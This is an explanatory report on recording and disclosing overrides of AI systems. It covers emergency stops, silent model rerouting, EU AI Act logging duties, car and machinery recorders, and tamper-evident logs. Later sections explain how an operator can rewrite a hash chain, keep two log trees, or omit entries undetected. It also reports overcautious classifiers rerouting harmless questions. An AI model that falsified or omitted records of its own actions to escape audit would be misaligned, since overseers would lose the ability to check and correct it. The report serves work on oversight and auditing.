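# Logging and disclosing overrides of AI systems: emergency stops, operator interventions and silent overrides

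## What counts as an override, and when it is silent

An override is an action that stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or that replaces or alters what the system would otherwise have done. Whoever runs the system can usually correct a result, swap one model for another or switch the whole system off. Overrides are an ordinary part of running AI safely, and EU law requires the makers of some systems to build in the means for them. But an override also changes what somebody receives, and that person may not know it happened. Organisations therefore need to decide what to record when they override a system, and whom to tell.

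The definition compares what happened with what the system would have done if left alone, so it needs a baseline. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses an office coffee machine to distinguish intervention from reconfiguration. Someone who turns the knob for one stronger cup has intervened if the machine then returns to its usual mixture, but has reconfigured it if the new setting stays. Likewise, a company that retrains a model for everybody sets a new baseline and overrides nothing, whereas a company that sends one customer's message to a different model from the one the customer picked has overridden that choice. Some cases have features of both. For example, a safety rule may run permanently, but each change it makes to an answer is still an override.

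### Four kinds of override

In the most familiar kind of override, a person rejects or changes a single output. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a system that Poland used between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support jobseekers got. An algorithm sorted them into three categories using age, education, work history and similar data, and job centre advisers had the authority to change the category. Such formal authority is poor evidence that people use it. The advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

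An automated safety rule can also override an AI system, with no person involved in the individual case. For example, a student might ask a chatbot about a chemical reaction for her homework. A classifier (an automated check that sorts requests or outputs into categories, such as permitted and risky) flags the question, and the student gets a refusal or an answer from a different, usually less capable model. Switching models this way is called fallback or rerouting. If the question was harmless, the flag was a false positive. Such rules can act on any number of messages a day, and the student has no human adviser there to ask.

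A company may halt its own system, as when an online shop suspends its customer-service bot for a weekend because the bot has started promising refunds the shop does not owe. AI developers also plan for halts of the model itself. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely wants to pause it or have it stop an action, and to voice any disagreement openly instead of resisting.

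Finally, a government may order a halt. For example, a regulator might find that an exam-marking system gives wrong grades and order its maker to disable it in every school. The nearest terms in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, are "recall" and "withdrawal". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither definition specifies who must take the measure, so both cover a company's own decision as well as an official order.

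An emergency stop is a halt to a system, or to access to it, because of a danger. The EU AI Act distinguishes stopping a system from correcting it. For high-risk systems (those in uses the law treats as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights), the European Commission's *Article 14* lists the power of human overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. It separately lists the power to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. In this report, "override" covers both.

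The difference still matters for anyone tracking what a system is doing, because a halt, unlike a correction to one output, lasts until someone reverses it. In the meantime, other people may go on relying on a system that is no longer running. Herrmann gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant because it brakes when cars pull in ahead of them, and who then sometimes forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

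### Who the operator is

Lawyers and AI companies use "operator" for different parties. In the EU AI Act, it is a collective term for six parties, listed in the European Commission's text of Article 3: the provider, the product manufacturer, the deployer, the authorised representative, the importer and the distributor. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the umbrella term lets lawmakers write common provisions for everyone in the chain and still tailor duties to each role. The term excludes "users" and "affected persons", who, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out, are not among the Act's actors.

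AI companies tend to use "operator" much more narrowly. Anthropic uses it for the companies and individuals that access Claude through its API, typically to build their own products. Anthropic and the users who type messages into those products are separate parties. A company that develops a model and sells access to it under its own name is an operator under the Act, as a provider, while in Anthropic's scheme the operators are ordinarily that company's customers.

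Here, an operator is anyone who runs an AI system and can in practice intervene in it. Suppose an airline builds a customer-service bot on a model it rents from an AI company. The airline can change the bot's instructions or take it offline, and the AI company can filter the model's answers or send requests to another model, so both are operators. An importer that only passes the product along is not an operator. The EDPS uses "human operator" to mean an individual with the training to supervise a system and the authority to overrule it. Such a person normally acts on behalf of the operator as defined here. One operator can override the system without the other's knowledge, so the airline may know no more about an override than its passengers do. Where a legal duty depends on the Act's roles, "provider" and "deployer" keep their legal meanings.

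### Four audiences

Information about an override can go to four places, and each has a different use for it.

The internal log is the nearest, an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. Its readers are the operator's engineers and auditors, and anyone who later obtains access. They need to know what triggered the override, what the system had produced or was about to do, what replaced it, and which person or rule was responsible. Herrmann adds that employees should note why they stepped in, since repeated similar corrections are a sign that the system itself needs changing.

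An authority, such as a market regulator, has more use for reports of serious events and recurring faults than for single entries. The affected person is whoever bears the effect of the override, whether or not that person uses the system. A passenger who chats with the airline's bot is both user and affected person, while the Polish jobseeker was affected without ever using the algorithm. Affected people need to know only whether an override happened to them and what they can do about it, but this is hard to learn from any other source. The public, including journalists and researchers, can judge policies and totals, such as how often a company's safety rules replace an answer and how often they do so by mistake.

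Disclosing an override to one of these audiences does not disclose it to the others. When the adviser moves a jobseeker from one category to another, the software could store the time, the old and new categories, the adviser's name and the reason. An auditor would then have a full record of the override. The jobseeker, however, receives a letter offering a certain level of support, and unless it mentions the change, she cannot know that the computer had proposed something else. The EDPS warns that people are not always aware that an automated system is making decisions about them, and someone who does not know about the system has little reason to suspect an override.

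Herrmann's design requirements distinguish documenting an intervention from making it visible. Operators must document interventions and their effects. It must also be clear when an intervention begins and ends, both to the person who makes it and to everyone it affects. His argument is analytical, and he notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so there is little evidence on how well it would work.

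### When an override is silent

An override is silent when it affects someone who is not told about it and cannot readily detect it. It can therefore be silent for one person and not for another. In one of Herrmann's examples, a smart home's alarm goes off and the owner cancels it. The owner knows about the override, but the security firm does not unless it has some way to verify that an inhabitant made the change. An override can be silent whether the operator keeps quiet on purpose or never built a way to notify people, and even if it benefits the person affected.

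The word "readily" matters because a person who has used one model every day for a year may sense from the tone of a reply that another has replaced it, but that is only a guess, and a newcomer could not make it. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to other models than the ones users had selected. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, reported that it was not particularly clear when the switches happened, and quoted one user's complaint about "silent overrides". That user had noticed the practice in general, but users could not easily tell which of their messages it had affected.

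Halting a whole service is harder to hide, because people find that a page no longer loads. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is a technical fault, a company's decision or a government's order. When a system works out of sight, a halt can be fully silent. A jobseeker would notice that her letter came late, but not that the sorting algorithm was off.

How much an affected person learns about an override is a matter of degree. At the lowest level, the operator says nothing. At the next, it makes a general disclosure, a statement in a policy or technical document that overrides of some kind can happen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, was a general disclosure. It announced the routing of sensitive conversations in advance, but users could not learn from it whether a particular message had been rerouted.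 An override disclosed only in general terms is still silent for the person whose case it changes.

Some systems disclose an override only if the user asks. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder observed that the switch is therefore obvious only to people who ask. This is the hard case for the definition, because the override remains silent for users who don't suspect it and so never ask, but is barely silent for those who do suspect it and can check in a few seconds, if the answer is accurate.

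A per-event notice tells the affected person that an override has happened in their case. The override is then no longer silent, even if the notice gives no reason. Anthropic sets a similar standard for Claude's own refusals. Whatever a business has instructed, Claude should be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic's example is an airline that instructs the bot not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. If a customer asks about the weather, the bot should say that it cannot discuss it. Anthropic concedes that its models do not always behave as intended. The standard also applies to the model's own behavior, and leaves open what a company should tell users when a filter outside the model replaces the answer.

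The fullest degree of disclosure is a notice of each override that gives a reason and a way to object. The EDPS asks for something close to this where automated systems make decisions about people. It calls for an explanation good enough for the person to understand, review and challenge the decision, and a clear route of appeal. People who get a notice without a reason can go elsewhere, but they need the reason to argue that the operator was wrong.

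### One chatbot message, four audiences

Suppose a woman pays for a chatbot that offers several models and picks one for its plain explanations. She asks how far apart her father should take two medicines. A classifier flags the message as risky, and a more cautious model answers it. The model she chose answers her next message, which is about train times.

The company's software logs the time, the model the woman had selected, the model that answered and the check that triggered the switch. An engineer can use this entry weeks later to work out whether the flag was a false positive. If the switch came before the selected model had written anything, the log will record the replacement but not what she would otherwise have read, because no original answer exists.

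An authority will probably not hear of an overcautious answer about medicines, because such an answer is not a "serious incident" unless harm follows. The European Commission's text defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An authority with access to the log could still look for patterns, such as a classifier that flags harmless questions more often in one language than in another.

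The public might learn from a help page that the company reroutes some messages, or from a published count how many. Neither would tell the woman about her own question. What she learns depends on the degree of visibility that the company has chosen:

| Degree of visibility | What the woman sees | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said | An answer that appears to come from her chosen model | Guess from the style, at best |
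| General disclosure only | The same answer; a help page mentions that sensitive messages may go to another model | Wonder about every answer she gets |
| Told if she asks | The same answer; the chatbot names the other model if she puts the question | Check, once she suspects something |
| Notice without a reason | A line beside the answer: another model wrote this | Weigh the answer differently, or ask a pharmacist |
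| Notice with a reason and a way to object | The same line, with the explanation that her message concerned medicines, and a button to dispute the switch | Rephrase the question, or report a false positive |

Her father is also an affected person, because he takes the medicines. He has no account with the company, so even the most detailed notice reaches him only if his daughter passes it on.

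## What the law requires to be recorded

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that people can override and that can keep logs, but no provision explicitly requires a log entry for each override. Whether the Act implies such a duty depends on the combined effect of Article 14 (human oversight), Article 12 (logging), and Articles 19 and 26(6) (how long organisations must keep the logs). Two narrower laws, one on cars that steer themselves within a lane and one on machinery, are more specific about what a record must contain, but neither covers overrides in general.

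### The power to override

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider must supply a high-risk system that lets its human overseers do five things, listed in paragraph 4 of the European Commission's text. Under points (a) to (c), overseers must be able to follow how the system is working and notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. Points (d) and (e) add the powers already described, to override an output and to stop the system, and point (d) also lets overseers decide not to use the system in a given situation. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, so a provider has some room to argue that its system needs only simple controls.

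The provider can build these controls into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. For example, the supplier of an exam-marking system might add a button that sends a script to a human marker, or might state in the instructions that a teacher must review every failing grade. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, according to the consolidated text of Article 26 in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Polish job centres whose managers discouraged advisers from changing the category the computer assigned would have struggled to meet that standard.

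Article 14 does not require anyone to record that they used these powers. A stop button that works but leaves no record satisfies point (e). Any duty to record an override has to come from the logging rules.

### What the logs are for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. For most of these systems, it sets out three purposes rather than a list of events, and the system must be able to record any events relevant to those purposes.

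One purpose of logging is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". The annotated copy of *Article 12* defines that term as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. This part of Article 12 therefore covers some of the lasting changes that Herrmann calls reconfigurations. If an employer permanently changes how a ranking tool weighs work experience, the log may have to help show it. The text does not mention a recruiter who departs from the ranking once.

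The logs must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how its system performs after sale. Finally, they must help deployers monitor the system in use. Depending on what they find, deployers may have to suspend the system and inform the authorities.

Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The last item relates to Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it.

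Even this list does not require a log to record overrides. Suppose a stadium's camera system matches a visitor with someone on a list of banned fans. One guard confirms the match, but a second decides that the visitor is a different man, so the stadium must not act on the match. The log must contain the matched image and identify both guards, but it need not show that the second guard disagreed. EU or national law can also lift the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The duty to name the verifiers refers back to the two-person rule, so it is unclear whether a log must name anybody in those cases.

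Article 26(10) also requires the police to document in the case file each time they use such a system to search recorded footage. When they search for a particular suspect, they generally need an authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours late. If the judge or authority refuses it, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. The Act does not specify what the file should still contain about the search after the police delete that data.

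### Whether each override needs an entry

There is a good argument that Article 12 covers overrides, at least when a person makes them inside the software. Overrides are some of the best evidence that a system is going wrong. If recruiters keep moving graduates of one university up the list, the tool is probably ranking them too low and may be treating some applicants unfairly. A deployer also cannot monitor a system properly if the log shows a hundred rankings but not that staff rejected forty of them.

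*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight that supports this reading. It distinguishes real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behavior over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. Developers will find it hard to learn from individual corrections if nobody recorded them.

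The wording of the Act suggests that it does not generally require overrides to be logged. The legislators required a record of human involvement only in Article 12(3)(d), which is confined to biometric identification. Article 12 also concerns events that a system can record automatically. If a recruiter reads the ranking, ignores it and telephones the candidate in 31st place, she has disregarded the output, as Article 14(4)(d) allows, but the software has registered nothing. It could log her decision only if the employer made recruiters enter their choices in it.

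The purposes of Article 12 also concern risks from the AI system, but Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. A manager who strikes qualified women from a sound shortlist does serious harm, yet a record of what he did is not obviously relevant to whether the system presents a risk. The record would still be relevant to a discrimination investigation, which is a reason to keep it even if Article 12 does not require it.

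Researchers who have tried to turn the Act into practical requirements have read it differently. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, developed a compliance toolkit with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and one annex into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their published sample question on Article 12 is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of risk. As evidence, they suggest logs of inputs, outputs and metadata, and automatic alerts when a fairness measure passes a threshold. The samples cover overrides under Article 14, as something recruiters should be able to do once they understand a score. A provider working from these samples would have to decide for itself whether to log overrides.

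*ComplianceAtlas*, by Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), is stricter. They work at the travel technology company Amadeus and have built software that looks for gaps in companies' compliance. Their scheme treats six fields as mandatory in a log: the system's ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator ID and any risk flags. It also counts a missing link between the log and the system's version as a gap. The list is sensible for an engineer, but it is their interpretation, and Article 12 does not prescribe these fields for high-risk systems in general.

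Where people can override a system within its own software, the Act probably requires the provider to make it possible to record overrides that bear on risk or on monitoring. It does not seem to contain a general duty to log every override. However, it is difficult to tell in advance which overrides will matter, so the simplest way to comply is to log them all. A provider that leaves overrides out should be ready to explain how else anyone would notice that users had stopped trusting the system. This reading could be wrong, since the relevant articles do not apply yet and no authority has had to enforce them.

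### Keeping the logs for six months

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs their systems generate. Under Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a provider must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

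Who controls the logs depends on how the customer gets the product. If an employer uses a ranking tool through the supplier's website, the logs may all be on the supplier's servers. If the employer runs the tool on its own computers, the logs will probably be there too. In a mixed arrangement, the supplier might hold the rankings while the employer holds the record of what its recruiters did with them. Each would comply by keeping its own records, and an auditor would have to combine them.

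Before signing a contract, an employer can check whether the tool's instructions for use mention overrides. Article 13, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. If they don't mention overrides, the employer should ask the supplier whether the tool records them, because Article 26(6) only requires the employer to keep logs that exist. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds little, since it refers to deployers' record-keeping duties "as appropriate".

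Six months is a minimum, and the articles do not state when the period begins. A longer period may well be "appropriate" for a hiring tool, because an applicant might learn from a colleague only eight months later that the company used AI, and then ask for an explanation under Article 86. But other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can provide for a different period. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under financial services law keep the logs with the documentation that this law already requires, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out for providers.

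The six-month minimum is also the easiest logging rule to check. Software built by Driouich and colleagues compares a company's stated retention period with six months, and it made no mistakes on this point in their tests. A method based on text similarity scored only 0.23 out of 1. The tests covered just 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, but they illustrate the risk that compliance teams will concentrate on what they can measure. A company can keep its logs for the required six months without having recorded any overrides.

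### Start dates and missing standards

As of October 2026, none of these duties applies, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, education or migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, certain regulated products.

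If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will generally apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that begins using a ranking tool in the summer of 2027 could therefore still be outside the logging rules in 2030. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

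The EU gave the lateness of technical standards as one reason for the delay. This matters a great deal for logging, because Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written to support EU legislation) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but only once the standard's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal.

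Two draft standards from 2025 cover logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is European and also covers transparency and human oversight. The drafts may help engineers decide what to record, but they create no presumption of compliance. An ISO standard would create one only after European standards bodies adopted it and its reference appeared in the Official Journal.

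Until then, providers have to decide for themselves which events to record and be able to defend the choice. The Commission could also settle the matter in the guidelines that the amended Act requires it to write on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Stating whether an override counts as a relevant event would remove much of the doubt.

### A recorder for cars

UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on certain roads, though the driver can override them at any time. According to its introduction, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the original version limited the systems to 60 km/h and to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

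The regulation requires each such car to have a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The recorder must make an entry whenever the driving system switches on or off. If the driver caused the switch-off, the entry must indicate how, for example by pressing the off button, turning the wheel or braking. The recorder must also log each request for the driver to take over, with its cause, as well as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry must include the date and the time to the second, and it must be possible to identify the software that was running.

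The list also includes the reduction or suppression of driver input. If a driver's sudden turn of the wheel would cause an imminent collision, the system may weaken or block it. The driver has then tried to override the system and failed. Investigators need to know about failed attempts at least as much as successful ones, though most discussions of override records assume that the intervention worked. The AI Act has no equivalent item. A high-risk system that did not respond to its stop button would surely count as presenting a risk, but no rule specifically requires the attempt to be recorded.

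The recorder is mainly meant to help authorities monitor safety and to show whether the person or the system was in control, which explains some of its limits. The entry need not name the driver, and the cause it gives is technical. A reader can see that the driver braked but not why. The driver may have seen a child near the road or mistaken a shadow for a hazard.

Before Britain lists a car with an automated lane keeping system as self-driving, the manufacturer must also explain how to download the recorder's data and how long the car retains it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, expects recorders to store data for a defined period and to give authorised parties access in a standardised format. The European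 Union planned to make Regulation 157 compulsory by adding it to the list of UN rules attached to its vehicle safety regulation.

A similar list for the whole AI Act would be hard to write. A driver has a few controls, and engineers know in advance every way to use them. High-risk AI ranges from exam marking to border control, and what counts as an override differs in each. This explains why Article 12 defines what must be recorded by its purpose, but not why the Act lacks even a short list for uses such as recruitment, where the possible actions (moving a candidate up or down, adding one or removing one) are nearly as few as in a car.

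### A tracing log for machines

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, before the AI Act's logging rules take effect. It requires control systems to keep a "tracing log" of data generated in relation to an intervention and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine has gone on the market. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. It may be used only to demonstrate that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

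This tracing log probably covers interference with a machine's software or hardware rather than every operator override, so it probably doesn't fill the gap in the AI Act. The regulation does not define "intervention", but its rules on protection against corruption use the word for legitimate or illegitimate interference with software or hardware. The tracing log's pairing with software versions suggests the same meaning. If a technician replaces the program that controls a robot arm's safety zone, the change belongs in the log. It is doubtful that the log must also show a worker hitting the emergency stop because the arm is swinging towards a colleague, even though that is an intervention in the ordinary sense.

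A separate rule comes closer for machines whose control logic can change as they operate ("self-evolving behavior"). These machines must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. Such a record could show what the arm's safety system was doing just before the worker pressed the button. But the required data covers the machine's decisions, so whether the record also includes the worker's action depends on the manufacturer's design.

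The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that the AI Act mostly does not regulate directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, and the provider's duty to keep logs under Article 19. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26(6), which sets the deployer's six-month duty to keep logs. A factory that runs a robot might therefore have no equivalent duty, unless the Commission or another law supplies one.

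### A recruiter overrules a ranking

Suppose a company advertises for a payroll specialist in March 2028 and receives 140 applications. It uses a ranking tool that went on the market in January 2028, so the AI Act's rules apply in full. The tool follows the stages that Punzi and colleagues describe. It extracts information from each CV, converts it into numerical form, scores it against the job description and draws up a shortlist of ten people. The company's staff make the final decision.

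A recruiter looks through the candidates below the cut-off and opens the CV of the woman in 31st place. It has an unusual two-column layout, and the tool has missed four years of payroll work. Punzi and colleagues mention varied layouts as one reason why extracting information from CVs is still difficult. The recruiter moves the candidate onto the shortlist. A full record of this override would have seven fields:

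| Field | Entry | Position under the AI Act | More specific rules elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Implied by the idea of an event log; no format prescribed | Biometric rule (start and end of use); UN Regulation 157 |
| System version | Ranking tool 4.2, with the release number of its language model | Not listed; useful for tracing modifications | UN Regulation 157; Machinery Regulation, for safety software |
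| Output shown | Ranked 31st of 140, not shortlisted | Probably required, as evidence of how the system works | Biometric rule, for the input that led to a match |
| Action | Added to shortlist | Arguably required if it bears on risk or monitoring | UN Regulation 157, for listed driver actions |
| Person | Recruiter 27 | Good practice | Biometric rule |
| Reason | Four years of payroll work missing from the extracted CV | Good practice | None; UN Regulation 157 covers only technical causes |
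| Still reversible? | Yes, rejections go out at 16:00 | Good practice | None |

The law does not expressly require a recruitment tool to record any field in the table. The case for an implied requirement is strongest for the output and the time, because a log without them could hardly serve any of the purposes in Article 12. There is also a good case for recording this particular action, since it points to a fault that could affect every applicant with a similar CV. Recording the person, the reason and whether the action can be reversed is only good practice.

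Recording the version number of the supplier's tool may not be enough, because the tool may run on a language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues warn that an update to such a model can make scores inconsistent. If the model's developer changes it without notice, the supplier's log will show version 4.2 both before and after the change. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. The supplier would be wise to ask for notice of updates and an identifier for each release.

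The output field should contain what the recruiter saw, which may differ from what the system calculated. Phiri (2026) raised this point in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a discussion platform run by the European Commission. She asks whether, six months after a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, the hospital could show what was on the screen, which model version produced the recommendation and whether the clinician could still have intervened. In a reply, Royce Priem argued that some of this information exists only at the moment of the decision, and nobody can reconstruct it unless the system captured it then.

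These are users' opinions and have no official standing. Phiri also promotes her own framework for such records and gives no data for her claim that few organisations could produce the full context. Priem's technical point is still sound. In the recruitment example, if the screen showed only a rank and the log holds only a score, an auditor may not be able to tell what the recruiter was reacting to.

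A staff number is usually enough for the person field and exposes less than a full name, but the employer must still treat it as personal data. Recruiters may stop disagreeing with the tool if they suspect that managers will use the log to count how often each recruiter does so. An employer can reduce this risk by limiting who may link the number to a name, and for what purpose.

Only the recruiter can give the reason, and it is best to ask for it immediately. In the same discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki observed that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect. "Better fit" can do the same in recruitment. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, expected automated monitoring agents to collect much of the evidence on oversight. They could store the screen and the version number without interrupting anyone, but Shiraki replied that they cannot provide a reason that nobody recorded.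 A short menu of reasons with an optional comment would probably be enough here.

The last field shows whether the override could still have its intended effect. At 10:42 the candidate had not yet heard from the company, so moving her onto the shortlist made a difference. Had the recruiter acted at 17:00, the tool would already have sent the rejection, and the candidate might have accepted another job that evening. The other six fields would look almost the same in both cases, so without the last field, someone reading the log would think that human oversight had worked in both.

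## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

An operator usually holds the only log of its own overrides, which makes that log weak evidence in a dispute. If a rejected applicant claims that a recruiter unfairly struck her off a shortlist, the employer can produce the log entry. But it could have edited that entry or left out others, and even an honest employer cannot prove that its log is genuine.

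*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for AI agents, which are models that act through software called a harness. The harness carries out the model's instructions and also writes the record of what happened. The paper found that none of the frameworks keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model did the audit, and a model from another vendor agreed with fifteen of its sixteen verdicts.

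Reading a record closely does not help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

### Three records in a hash chain

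A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, the software calculates each entry's hash from its number, its contents and the previous hash. Three overrides from the hiring company's log might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64:

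| No. | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42, recruiter 27 adds candidate 31 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:05, recruiter 12 removes candidate 4, no reason given | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 11:20, recruiter 27 adds candidate 18 | b204 | 09fa |

Months later, candidate 4 complains, and a manager edits record 2 to add the reason "lacks payroll qualification". The contents of record 2 now produce the hash e93d, which does not match the stored b204. If the manager replaces b204 with e93d, the check fails at record 3, which still gives b204 as the previous hash. So the manager also recalculates record 3, and its hash becomes 51c8. The chain is consistent again, and someone who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

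The edit is detectable only if someone outside the manager's control recorded the original last hash, 09fa. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that anyone with full control of the software's log can rewrite the chain from any point or cut off its end. A shortened chain is still valid, so the outsider needs the number of entries as well as the latest hash. Including a secret key in the hash calculation stops people who can write to the log but lack the key. It would not stop a manager who has both write access and the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which let people add entries but not change them. Outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

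The company can remedy this with little effort by sending its latest hash and entry count to an auditor every hour. The manager then has at most an hour to falsify a record unnoticed, and the auditor learns nothing about the candidates.

### Merkle trees

To check that record 2 belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. In a log of a million overrides, this is slow and exposes a lot of other people's data. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses such trees for public logs of certificates, the digital documents browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine.

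Suppose there are seven override records. The software hashes each one, then hashes the results together in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6), leaving 7 unpaired. It combines the first two pairs into a hash for records 1 to 4, and the third pair and 7 into a hash for records 5 to 7. Combining those two gives the root, a single hash that depends on all seven records. The software puts one byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a combined hash as a record.

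An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 4, the operator supplies three hashes: those of record 3, of the pair 1 and 2, and of the group 5 to 7. The auditor hashes record 4, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each extra hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover, so twenty are enough for a million records (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. An applicant could check that her record is in the log without seeing anybody else's.

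A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. If an auditor noted the root when the log had four records and it now has seven, the operator supplies the hash of records 5 to 7, and the auditor combines it with the old root. The result should match the new root, but it won't if someone has edited record 2 in the meantime. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but for a million records the maximum is 21.

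This design is older than today's AI systems. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* described a very similar tree for an untrusted logger, which auditors check by repeatedly demanding proofs. *Right to History* (2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents and cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

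However, an operator could maintain two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to applicants. Laurie and colleagues concede that their proofs do not prevent this. The regulator and applicants would have to compare roots to detect it, which applicants are unlikely to do unless someone publishes the roots in one place. The transparency.dev guide *Transparency Logs* adds that people can also record lies in a log, and compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches.

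### Overrides that nobody wrote down

Hashes show that nobody has changed a written record, but not that the operator recorded every override. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this limit for claims that an agent always followed a policy, and the same reasoning applies to overrides. If one employer made three overrides and logged them all, and another made the same three plus a fourth that it left out, both could produce identical entries, signatures and hashes, including the hashes they gave an auditor. A test that uses only this material must give the same result for both, so it cannot safely certify that a log is complete. But one reliable outside record of a missing override is enough to show that a log is incomplete.

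Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can miss falsification that happens as the record is written. They gave a coding tool a hash chain over its own record, then made the tool leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

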